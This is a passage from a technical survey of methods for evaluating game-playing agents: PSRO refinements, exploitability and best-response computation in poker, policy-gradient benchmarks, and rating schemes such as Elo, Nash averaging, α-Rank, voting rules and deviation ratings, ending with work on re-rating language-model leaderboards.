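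Weak training therefore makes results look better than they should, because a poor trainer finds smaller gains than a good one and reaches any stopping threshold sooner. Bighashdel and colleagues report a more cautious name for the result, a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, which means only that nobody refuted the equilibrium with the resources available.

An imperfect response can also misdirect the rest of the run. In a rock-paper-scissors example from Smith and colleagues, player 1 starts with an agent that mostly plays scissors, and player 2 answers with rock. Player 1 then trains a response to rock that scores 80% against it, but paper is the best response to this imperfect agent, so player 2 adds paper. In the resulting equilibrium, player 2 mixes rock and paper evenly. PSRO would have player 1 respond with paper, but player 1's agents still could not form the true equilibrium.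 Adding rock is more useful, and Smith and colleagues reach it by averaging the values that player 2's two agents assign to each throw. Both rate scissors moderately well, so the averaged opponent plays scissors and player 1 learns rock.

To compare runs more fairly, they also measured regret against held-out agents from independent PSRO runs, although these agents can miss the same strategies because they were trained by the same method. One could test the trainer directly by giving it an opponent with a planted weakness and checking whether it finds the counter-strategy.

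### Refinements from 2022 to 2026

In ordinary PSRO, a rise in the measured gain is hard to interpret because adding a strategy to the table can make the equilibrium easier to beat. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which E beats D by 1, F beats E by 2, and D and F tie. A population containing only D loses 1 to its best response, E. Once E is added, the equilibrium is to play only E, which loses 2 to F. A mixture of two thirds D and one third E would lose only two thirds of a point to either E or F.

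McAleer and colleagues' "anytime" version of double oracle always chooses the least exploitable mixture that the population can form. With exact best responses, the mixture's exploitability never rises, so a rise in the measured gain must come from noise or from a weakness that earlier training missed. In the running example, with a trainer that doesn't know about X, the measured gain would fall from 1 to one third to 0. It would jump back to 1 when X appears, which would be evidence that the earlier zero was wrong. In practice the responses are approximate, and they found that exploitability could still rise somewhat.

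They also proposed adding a randomized agent in each round alongside the usual best response. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 throws, a method that adds only deterministic agents needs all 50 before it can form the equilibrium, whereas one agent that randomizes evenly would be enough. In their experiments, adding randomized agents speeds up the early rounds considerably, but the method tends to level off at a higher exploitability than the anytime version without them. If only one agent remains in the support, it may now be an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so the analyst has to look at how it plays before concluding that the population has narrowed.

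Another refinement replaces the payoff table, which records only the final result of each match, with a game tree. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) uses a tree that also records selected moves, chance events and what each player observed. If two agents respond identically to one chance event but differently to another, matches with either agent improve the estimates for the part of the tree they share. The paper proves that, with high probability, the tree gives more accurate payoffs than a table built from the same simulations, which makes it easier to tell a real advantage from luck.

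A tree also lets analysts examine positions that equilibrium play never reaches. For example, an agent might reject any offer below 90% of a sum of money, although rejection leaves both sides with nothing. If the opponent always offers 90%, this can be a Nash equilibrium, and the threat looks effective because nobody tests it. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out by requiring each player to act sensibly at every decision point, given reasonable beliefs about what has happened so far. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) used this stricter equilibrium in step 2 of a tree-based PSRO. It produced better empirical games than an ordinary Nash equilibrium did in the paper's experiments on games with complex hidden information. The check covers only the positions and moves in the estimated tree,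 so it would still miss an exploit that no agent has tried.

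## Exploitability: the loss to the strongest counter-strategy

Regret against a pool of agents is only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. Exploitability accounts for every strategy the program allows, so it doesn't depend on which other agents took part in training, but measuring it requires finding the best counter-strategy, which is hard.

Poker researchers had a practical reason to want such a measure, because they had only noisy tournament results to rank their programs by.

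### The formula

Many games favor one seat, so the definition has the agent play both. Let π₁ be the agent's strategy as player 1, π₂ its strategy as player 2, and J(a, b) player 1's expected result when player 1 uses a and player 2 uses b. In a two-player zero-sum game:

exploitability(π) = [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

The first term is what the best possible opponent wins from the agent when the opponent is player 1. The second is what the agent gets as player 1 against the best possible opponent. Half the difference is the opponent's average winnings if it plays each seat half the time.

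Any advantage of moving first appears in both terms and cancels. In one small board game, 3-by-3 dark hex, player 1 can always win. A perfect agent therefore loses every game as player 2 to a perfect opponent, but its exploitability is still (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. A pair of strategies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium. (Some papers report NashConv, which leaves out the division by two.)

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so the formula reduces to the best responder's winnings. Against an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the exploitability is 0.25. The second column below adds X, which crashes the opponent's program.

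| Strategy | Rock-paper-scissors | With X available |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rock | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0.25 | 1 |
| One third each | 0 | 1 |
| All X | not available | 0 |

Exploitability detects the all-rock population, whose win rate looked the same as that of other populations. But it gives X the same score as perfect play. A low score means that an agent is hard to beat in the game as programmed, which may differ from the game the designers intended.

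Collusion in a zero-sum game usually raises exploitability. If two sides take turns throwing games, a best responder wins more by not throwing its share. Agents that settle for draws are harder to judge. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play, so an agent that always draws there can have zero exploitability.

### Walking the game tree

When players have private information, a best responder has to choose one action for all the situations it can't tell apart. Kuhn poker is small enough to show how this works. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and gets one card, and the only possible bet is one more chip.

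Suppose the agent moves first, always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bluffs with the jack half the time. The responder has the queen and faces a bet. The agent is equally likely to have the king or the jack, so the probability that it has the king and bets is 0.5, and the probability that it has the jack and bets is 0.25. The responder compares two totals:

- **Call:** 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × (+2) = −0.5
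- **Fold:** (0.5 + 0.25) × (−1) = −0.75

Calling is better. If the agent bluffed with only one jack in ten, the responder should fold, because the totals would be −0.55 for folding and −0.9 for calling. Choosing the better action separately for each of the agent's cards would overstate the exploitability, because the responder would call the jack and fold to the king as if it could see the agent's card.

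The full calculation does this for the whole game:

1. Move down the tree from the start, keeping track of how likely the agent and the deal are to lead to each situation.
2. At the end of each line of play, multiply the possible results by those probabilities and add them up.
3. Moving back up, add the values of the branches wherever the agent or chance moves.
4. Wherever the responder moves, keep the action with the highest total.

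The value at the root of the game tree is the best responder's expected winnings. To get the exploitability, we repeat the traversal with the best responder in the other seat and average the two values.

### Exact answers for limit hold'em

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. Visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) reduced the time needed to compute a best response to about a day.

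Their main idea was to walk a smaller tree that contains only public events, such as bets and shared cards, and to handle all the private hands at each point together. The agent can't see the responder's hand, so its betting probabilities are the same for all 1,326 hands the responder might have, and the program needs to look them up only once. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength made comparing them at the end of a game 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller. The calculation still needed 76 days of processor time, which they split among 72 processors.

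The poker figures below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. A program that folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities from 135 to 422. Much of this spread was not visible in the tournament results, where the least exploitable program lost by only 3 per game to the top-ranked one, whose exploitability was 300.

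The measurements also revealed a form of overfitting. Solving the full game took too much computation, so most teams solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands together, and used the solution in real poker. As the solver ran, its strategy's exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Larger simplified games still reduced exploitability in the full game, and the University of Alberta's entries became less exploitable over four years.

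### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players choose their bet sizes, which raises the number of decision points above 10¹⁶⁰. Computing an exact best response was infeasible, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed local best response, an approximation that takes little computation.

Local best response needs access to the opponent's strategy. At the start of a hand, it treats all the private hands the opponent could have as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the opponent would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It chooses its own action by looking one move ahead, assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the game.

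For example, suppose the pot has 100 chips and local best response is considering a bet of 100. The opponent would fold 40% of the time, and local best response would win 45% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips

If checking would win the 100 chips 55% of the time, it is worth 55, so local best response bets.

They ran it against four strong competition programs, trying several sets of allowed bets. The table gives the largest loss for each program in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750.

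| Program | Loss to local best response |
|---|---:|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

Each program would therefore have done better against this opponent by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had differed by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand when they played one another. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, even though Act1 was less exploitable by this measure. Most of the losses came from grouping cards together, since local best response still won heavily when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips.

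Local best response plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, though sometimes a poor one. Against a player that always calls, the best response waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 because it bet too early. Forcing it to wait until the third round of betting raised its winnings to 49.

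The bound can fail badly, as it did for a program that solved a version of the game with every card but few bet sizes. With betting restricted to those sizes, a full best response would win 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program, but local best response lost 536. When Lisý and Bowling allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403. An analyst who had tried only the first set of bet sizes would have thought the program much less exploitable than it was.

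### Why an exploitable agent can still win

Polaris, a limit hold'em program, beat professional players in a match in 2008. Johanson and colleagues later found that its five component strategies had exploitabilities between 227 and 264 thousandths of a big blind per game, around five times what a strong professional aims to win.

Exploitability measures an agent's result against its worst-case opponent, which knows the agent's whole strategy. A human opponent has to discover the agent's weaknesses from a limited number of hands. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without prior knowledge of the strategy would be unlikely to win even the 135 available against the least exploitable program they tested.

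Average performance does not measure exploitability. An agent that beats 99 opponents by one point and loses to the hundredth by one point averages +0.98, but its exploitability is at least 1 in a symmetric game. Conversely, an unexploitable strategy may win very little from weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against a player who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper wins every round. PULPO, one of the 2010 poker programs, had a high exploitability of 399 as a tradeoff for winning more from weak opponents, and it won the event that rewarded total winnings.

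High exploitability therefore doesn't prove that a strategy is degenerate. Polaris's wins over professionals presumably reflected real skill at poker, though it was far from perfect. How easily an opponent could find the counter-strategy matters too. Anyone can work out how to beat a player who always chooses rock, but finding the counter-strategies behind the losses in the table above required full access to each program's betting probabilities.

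### A control with a frozen opponent

An agent's score in self-play can fall because the agent got worse or because its opponent learned to exploit it. Freezing the opponent separates these causes. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) used this control in Kuhn poker. Halfway through training, Kujur removed all of the first player's choices, so that it always checked and then folded to any bet. Its self-play average fell from −0.041 to −0.926 chips per hand. Against a frozen opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, the same player lost an average of only 0.228 chips per hand.

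The best response to a player that always folds is to always bet, which wins one chip every hand. The learning opponent moved at random 15% of the time, so it checked in about 7.5% of hands. Those hands break even on average, so the folding player's expected result is −0.925 chips per hand.

The equilibrium opponent bets with every king and a third of its jacks, and checks with the queen. The forced player loses a chip whenever the opponent has the king. When the opponent has the jack, the forced player wins a chip two thirds of the time and folds, losing a chip, the rest of the time, for an average of +1/3. The forced player breaks even when the opponent has the queen. Since each card is equally likely, the forced player's average result is −1/3 + 1/9 = −2/9, or about −0.222 chips per hand.

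The forced player behaves identically in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from the opponent adapting. The setting is very artificial because real agents rarely lose every choice at once, and Kujur acknowledges that when a player has no choices, the game reduces to finding a best response. The control is still useful for ordinary training runs.

### Seven algorithms on five larger games

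Until recently, most papers on training agents for hidden-information games reported exact exploitability only for tiny games, often Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with 936 information states. An information state is everything a player has seen and done before a decision. For larger games, researchers usually relied on matches between agents, but the results can be hard to interpret when agents beat each other in a cycle.

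*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) presents a tool that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games. The tool uses a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree and takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

| Game | Information states (millions) | Value to player 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
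| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.02 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.55 |

In liar's dice, players bid on the total roll while seeing only their own dice. The other four are 3-by-3 board games in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

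They used the tool to test whether training a population or using other specialized methods is necessary. Three of their seven algorithms, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, were generic policy-gradient methods, which play games and then raise the probability of moves that turned out well. The other four were specialized: PSRO; NFSP, which is based on fictitious play; ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimization, the standard technique behind strong poker programs; and R-NaD, a less standard policy-gradient method developed for the board game Stratego.

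Plain self-play tends to cycle in games like these. All three generic methods also reward randomness and limit how much the strategy changes in each update, which may explain why they can work. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a reward for randomness pushes an agent that always plays rock back towards playing each move equally often.

The comparison covered 50 sets of training settings for each combination of algorithm and game, with three random seeds per set. The best five sets were then rerun with ten new seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

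PSRO did poorly in three of the four board games and succeeded only sporadically in the fourth, dark hex. The maximum exploitability in these games is 1, meaning that a best responder wins every game. With the median settings, PSRO's exploitability was 0.99 or higher in all four. This wouldn't have been visible in PSRO's own payoff table.

When Rudolph and colleagues trained each new PSRO agent for longer, raising the range of training lengths twentyfold, even the best tenth of the settings got worse. One likely reason is that this left time for fewer agents. Fictitious play, which also builds up a collection of best responses, can be slow even when each response is exact. After 512 rounds, its exploitability in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe was still 0.29, compared with less than 0.001 for the best variants of counterfactual regret minimization.

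The amount of randomness made a large difference to how well the generic methods did. They did best on average when the entropy coefficient, which rewards randomness, was between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Some of self-play's poor reputation in these games may therefore come from setting the coefficient too low.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of PSRO and NFSP and one method based on counterfactual regret minimization. They also expected the generic methods to win and chose the tuning procedure themselves, though they published every run. Other settings might have suited the specialized methods better, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Newer versions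 of PSRO could do better, but the papers that introduce them often report results on other games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for instance, uses two small poker games, a smaller version of liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, tested the same idea on small simulated auctions for companies. PPO and PPG were again the best learning methods. In the main auction their exploitabilities were 0.016 and 0.013, against 0.496 for NFSP. But PSRO with exact best responses reached 0.005 in 44 seconds, while PPO and PPG took about 300 seconds. This suggests that PSRO did poorly in the larger games more because learning each response was slow and inaccurate than because it keeps a population. Naboulsi tuned the learning rate only for policy-gradient methods, which somewhat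 favored PPO and PPG over the other learning methods.

In the auctions, exploitability also depended on which version of an agent was measured. In one test, PPO's play averaged over the second half of training had an exploitability of 0.021, but the final version, which was still cycling around the equilibrium, had an exploitability of 0.052.

Fan and Farina (2026) improved the generic methods further in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Policy-gradient training depends on estimating each move's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average move in that position. The usual estimator uses what happened later in the game, including the players' random choices. In many single-agent tasks that randomness fades as the agent learns, but in a hidden-information game it has to remain because a predictable player is exploitable.

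Fan and Farina use the example of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a point if two hidden coins match and loses a point otherwise. If player 2 chooses at random, heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so the true advantage of each is 0. But the usual estimate is +1 or −1 each time, depending on player 2's choice. Fan and Farina's estimator instead averages over player 2's possible choices, which gives 0 if the learned values are accurate.

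With this change, exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than with tuned versions of PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent in liar's dice and the two abrupt board games, with about 5% more computation. The comparison didn't include PSRO, so the result strengthens the case for well-tuned self-play but doesn't add to the evidence against populations. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) also accept that well-tuned policy-gradient methods reach excellent strategies when simulation is plentiful, and they concentrate on cases where it is resource-intensive.

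For no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina had to rely on matches. Their agent beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. This result is encouraging but gives little information about the worst case, since the 2016 Slumbot also did well in matches and lost heavily to local best response. The usual alternative is to train an adversary against the finished agent, as *NashPG* (2025) does for games too large for exact calculation. Like local best response, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

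## Ratings that withstand cycles and copies, from 2018

Measuring exploitability requires a strong counter-strategy, but researchers often have only a table of match results. They usually summarize the table by giving each agent a rating, a single number for its strength. Elo, the best-known rating system, comes from chess. It handles cycles and near copies of the same agent poorly, and self-play populations often contain both.

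### How Elo works

Elo turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. After each match, the ratings move towards the result:

new rᵢ = rᵢ + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. If K = 32 and a player beats an opponent rated 200 points higher, the player gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the opponent loses the same amount.

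Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors. Elo favors the player with the higher rating, so paper would have to be rated above rock, scissors above paper, and rock above scissors, which would put rock above itself. If the three play one another equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and Elo gives each side a 50% chance in matches that one side always wins.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a similar failure in real data from Go in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). A version of AlphaGo that used a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version that used a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version always beat another Go program, Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings.

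### How copies distort an average

Suppose a population contains two rocks, one paper and one scissors. Averaging each agent's payoff over all four, including itself, gives:

- **Paper:** (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = +0.25
- **Each rock:** (0 + 0 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0
- **Scissors:** (−1 − 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.25

When a rock-paper-scissors population contains extra copies of rock, paper looks best and scissors worst, though no throw is better than another. A training run that saves its agent at regular intervals unintentionally produces many near copies whenever learning slows.

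Elo has the same problem, since it is essentially an average too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the population, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close matches against B outweigh the lopsided ones between A and C.

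### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed averaging over a Nash equilibrium of the table instead of over all agents equally. An agent's Nash average is its expected payoff against the equilibrium mixture p*:

score(i) = Σⱼ p*ⱼ × payoff(i, j)

With two rocks, the equilibrium puts one third of the weight on paper, one third on scissors and one third on the two rocks combined. Every agent scores 0, however many copies of rock are added.

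The rocks can divide their third in any proportion, so there are many equilibria. The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the scores in this case, but in others it does. Suppose A beats C by 1 while B draws with both. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. C scores −1 if all the weight is on A, and 0 if all of it is on B. Nash averaging therefore uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the one that spreads the weight most evenly. A symmetric zero-sum table has exactly one such equilibrium. Here it gives A and B half each, so C scores −0.5.

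Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds as payoffs, so a 99% win rate gives a payoff of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A 100% win rate would give an infinite payoff, so the table below keeps the payoffs of +1, 0 and −1. It also includes X, the strategy that beats all three throws by crashing the opponent's program.

| Agent | Plain average | Nash average | Plain average with X | Nash average with X |
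|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each rock | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −1 |
| Paper | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −0.40 | −1 |
| X | not present | not present | +0.80 | 0 |

Once X is present, it takes all the weight in the equilibrium, so the Nash average measures only how an agent does against X, and every other agent scores −1. In rock-paper-scissors this loses little information, because the throws were already equal. But if the other agents were chess programs, a beginner might score −1 against the best program before X was added, and a master −0.4. Afterwards the beginner, the master and the best program would all score −1. An analyst can recover the differences between them by removing X and recalculating.

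Small changes in the table can also have large effects. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 beats agent 2 by 1.5, agent 2 beats agent 3 by 1.5, and agents 1 and 3 tie. All three have a Nash average of 0. If agent 1 beats agent 3 by just 0.02 and the other two margins rise to 1.51, all the weight moves to agent 1 and agent 2's score drops to −1.51. Estimated payoffs often contain errors of that size, so it is worth checking whether small changes to the data alter a ranking.

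### Splitting the table into skill and cycles

Simple arithmetic separates the transitive and cyclic parts of a symmetric zero-sum payoff table. Each agent's rating is its average payoff. The transitive part of a matchup is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the payoff.

Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. If each agent scores 0 against itself, the average scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

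| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A against B | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B against C | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| A against C | +1 | +2 | −1 |

In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 6 for the transitive part and 3 for the cyclic part, add up to 9, the sum of the squared results in the table. By this measure, the table is one third cyclic.

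Yet the complete table contains no cycle, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, make the general point that a cyclic part produces an actual cycle only when it dominates the transitive part. If the cyclic part in the example were three times as large, C would beat A by 1, creating a cycle.

Elo can be exactly right only when the cyclic part of the log-odds is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues used the same split to build multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which gives each agent a rating and a short list of numbers that approximate the cyclic part. With two extra numbers per agent, mElo predicted the right favorite in all three of the Go pairings above, giving 72%, 98% and 55% for results of 70%, 100% and 60%. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) bases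 a Bayesian rating model on the same split.

The split has two drawbacks for detecting degenerate play. First, copies distort it because it starts from plain averages. Adding a second rock to rock, paper, scissors gives paper a rating of +0.25 and scissors −0.25, so a purely cyclic game appears to have a skill component. Second, the split can put an exploit's entire advantage in the part that an analyst would normally interpret as skill. In the four-agent table of rock, paper, scissors and X, the averages are −0.25 for each throw and +0.75 for X. The difference of 1 equals X's margin in every match, so none of X's advantage appears in the cyclic part.

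### Comparing whole populations

When no single agent is best, it can make more sense to rate the population. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues define relative population performance. One side may use any mixture of agents from population P and the other any mixture from population Q. The measure is P's expected payoff when both sides choose their mixtures optimally:

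v(P, Q) = max over p min over q of Σᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ × payoff(i, j)

For example, let P contain rock and paper, and let Q contain all three throws. P's best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses an average of one third of a point against either paper or scissors, so v(P, Q) = −1/3. Adding scissors to P raises this to 0. Adding another rock changes nothing, and no addition to P can lower v(P, Q), because the mixture can always give the new agent zero weight.

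This measure can distinguish cycling from progress if a run has saved its old agents. If the run has cycled from rock to paper to scissors, its latest generation plays only scissors and scores −1 against the full collection, because the collection can play rock. In the number-naming game, where the higher number wins, a latest generation that always names 9 scores 0 against a collection of agents that name 3 to 9.

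A population can score high even if its typical member is weak. If the best chess program is unbeatable, a population with one copy of it and 99 beginners ties with a population of 100 copies. The measure shows what the population contains, so it suits a researcher who can choose which agents to use. Containing X would also raise a population's score.

### α-Rank

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, and such games can have several equilibria with different values. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing among them by ranking agents by how long they would last in a simulated process of evolution. The paper tests this method on agents for Go, chess, poker and simulated soccer.

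In its simplest version, α-Rank imagines a population of m individuals that all use the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a different agent, and the switch either spreads to everyone or dies out. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out the steps:

1. For each pair of agents, calculate the newcomer's payoff advantage, d.
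2. Convert it into a probability of taking over: (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)), or 1/m if d is zero.
3. Use these probabilities to calculate how often the population moves from each agent to each other agent.
4. Find the long-run share of time that the population spends on each agent, and rank the agents by it.

The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. With α = 1 and ten individuals, a newcomer with a payoff advantage of 1 has a 63% chance of taking over, while one with a disadvantage of 1 has about a 1 in 13,000 chance. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, notes that the ranking needs a fairly high α.

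In rock-paper-scissors, the population moves from rock to paper to scissors and back, spending a third of its time on each. So α-Rank can represent a cycle, but copying an agent still changes the ratings. With two rocks and a very high α, either rock can take over from scissors, so the population leaves scissors twice as fast. It then spends 40% of its time on paper and 20% on each of the other three agents. Adding X has the same effect as in Nash averaging. Once the population uses X, no newcomer has an advantage, so X's share approaches 100% as α rises.

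### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task counts as a vote that ranks the agents, or each match counts as a vote for the winner over the loser, and a voting rule combines the votes. They particularly recommend the maximal lotteries rule. For every pair of agents, it subtracts the number of votes favoring the second from the number favoring the first. It then treats these margins as payoffs in a game and finds a Nash equilibrium.

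The mathematics is close to that of Nash averaging, but the inputs are votes, which contain only an order, so tasks don't need a common scale. When Lanctot and colleagues considered the raw scores of eight learning agents on 54 Atari games, they found that Nash averaging would put all its weight on a skiing game because its scores are below −10,000. Even after they rescaled the scores, only four games had any weight, and four agents tied for first. When they added a human and an agent that moves at random, again only four games had weight, just one of them from the previous four, and the human joined the tie for first. All nine voting rules they tried ranked one agent, Rainbow, first among the original eight, and adding the two newcomers barely changed the order of the rest. The disadvantage of voting is that it ignores the size of differences in scores.

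Nash averaging ignores duplicate tasks, while a voting rule counts each copy as another vote. Lanctot and colleagues think counting copies is an advantage, because evaluators can give important tasks more weight. But on a leaderboard where anyone can submit tasks, people can also influence the ranking by submitting the same task repeatedly.

Copies of agents are less of a problem for some voting rules. Maximal lotteries are immune to them, and Ranked Pairs guarantees that copies won't change the winner in an ordinary election, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

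Lanctot and colleagues also describe an iterative version of maximal lotteries that removes the winners, recalculates, and repeats until no agents remain. This is useful when a population contains an exploit. X would win the first round alone, and rock, paper and scissors would tie in the second. In the chess example, the best ordinary program would win the second round, although the Nash average could no longer distinguish it from a beginner.

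### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is immune to copies only in two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended this immunity to any number of players and any payoffs by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. Here, a mediator draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, and no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before the draw. A strategy's rating is how much a player would gain by committing to it:

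rating(s) = expected payoff from always playing s − expected payoff from following the mediator

At equilibrium this is never above 0. There can be many equilibria, so the method picks one where the highest rating is as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings that can't go lower and repeats this for the rest. A copy always has the same rating as the original, so it doesn't affect the outcome. In two-player zero-sum games the method gives the same results as Nash averaging, apart from a constant, so X would still rank first.

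Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 if they choose the same throw, and some wins are worth more than others. They added a fourth strategy, which plays the game's equilibrium mixture. A plain average ranked rock first and this unexploitable mixture third, while deviation ratings rated all four strategies equally. When they filled the population with strategies close to paper, the plain average favored scissors instead, but the deviation ratings stayed equal.

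### Re-rating the language-model leaderboards

Companies compete for places on language model leaderboards, many of which use Elo. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a user submits a prompt, compares two models' answers and chooses the better one. The ratings therefore depend on which prompts users submit.

Marris and colleagues re-rated models from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. They set up a three-player game. Two players choose models, and each receives the difference between its model's score and the other's. The third chooses a task and receives the size of that difference, so it gains most from tasks that separate the models. Elo and plain averaging gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings produced a four-way tie for first between GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each of which was especially good at a different task.

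Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how ratings change when someone floods a leaderboard with similar prompts. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, their equilibrium ratings mostly agreed with Elo, with a few models differing by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply with 250 extra prompts, but it still ranked first in the equilibrium ratings with 500 extra. Gemini may have rated its own answers too highly, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the comparison between rating methods doesn't depend on which model was best.

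Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy didn't prevent copies from affecting the ratings in this three-player game. If a player has options A and B, and eight copies of B are added, spreading the weight as evenly as possible gives A a tenth of it instead of half. Liu and colleagues used a different measure of entropy that treats options with the same payoffs as one. This guarantees that copies won't affect the ratings only if they are exact, though they found that the rankings changed gradually with near copies.

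In their simulation of model development, each model had a level in several skills, each prompt tested a mixture of skills, and every new model had to reach first place. When Elo determined first place, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the prompts tested most. Adding prompts that separated the existing models well strengthened this specialization. With equilibrium ratings, the models improved across different skills. So if self-play training selects agents by Elo, the rating itself can push the population towards narrow strategies.

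### The case for Elo

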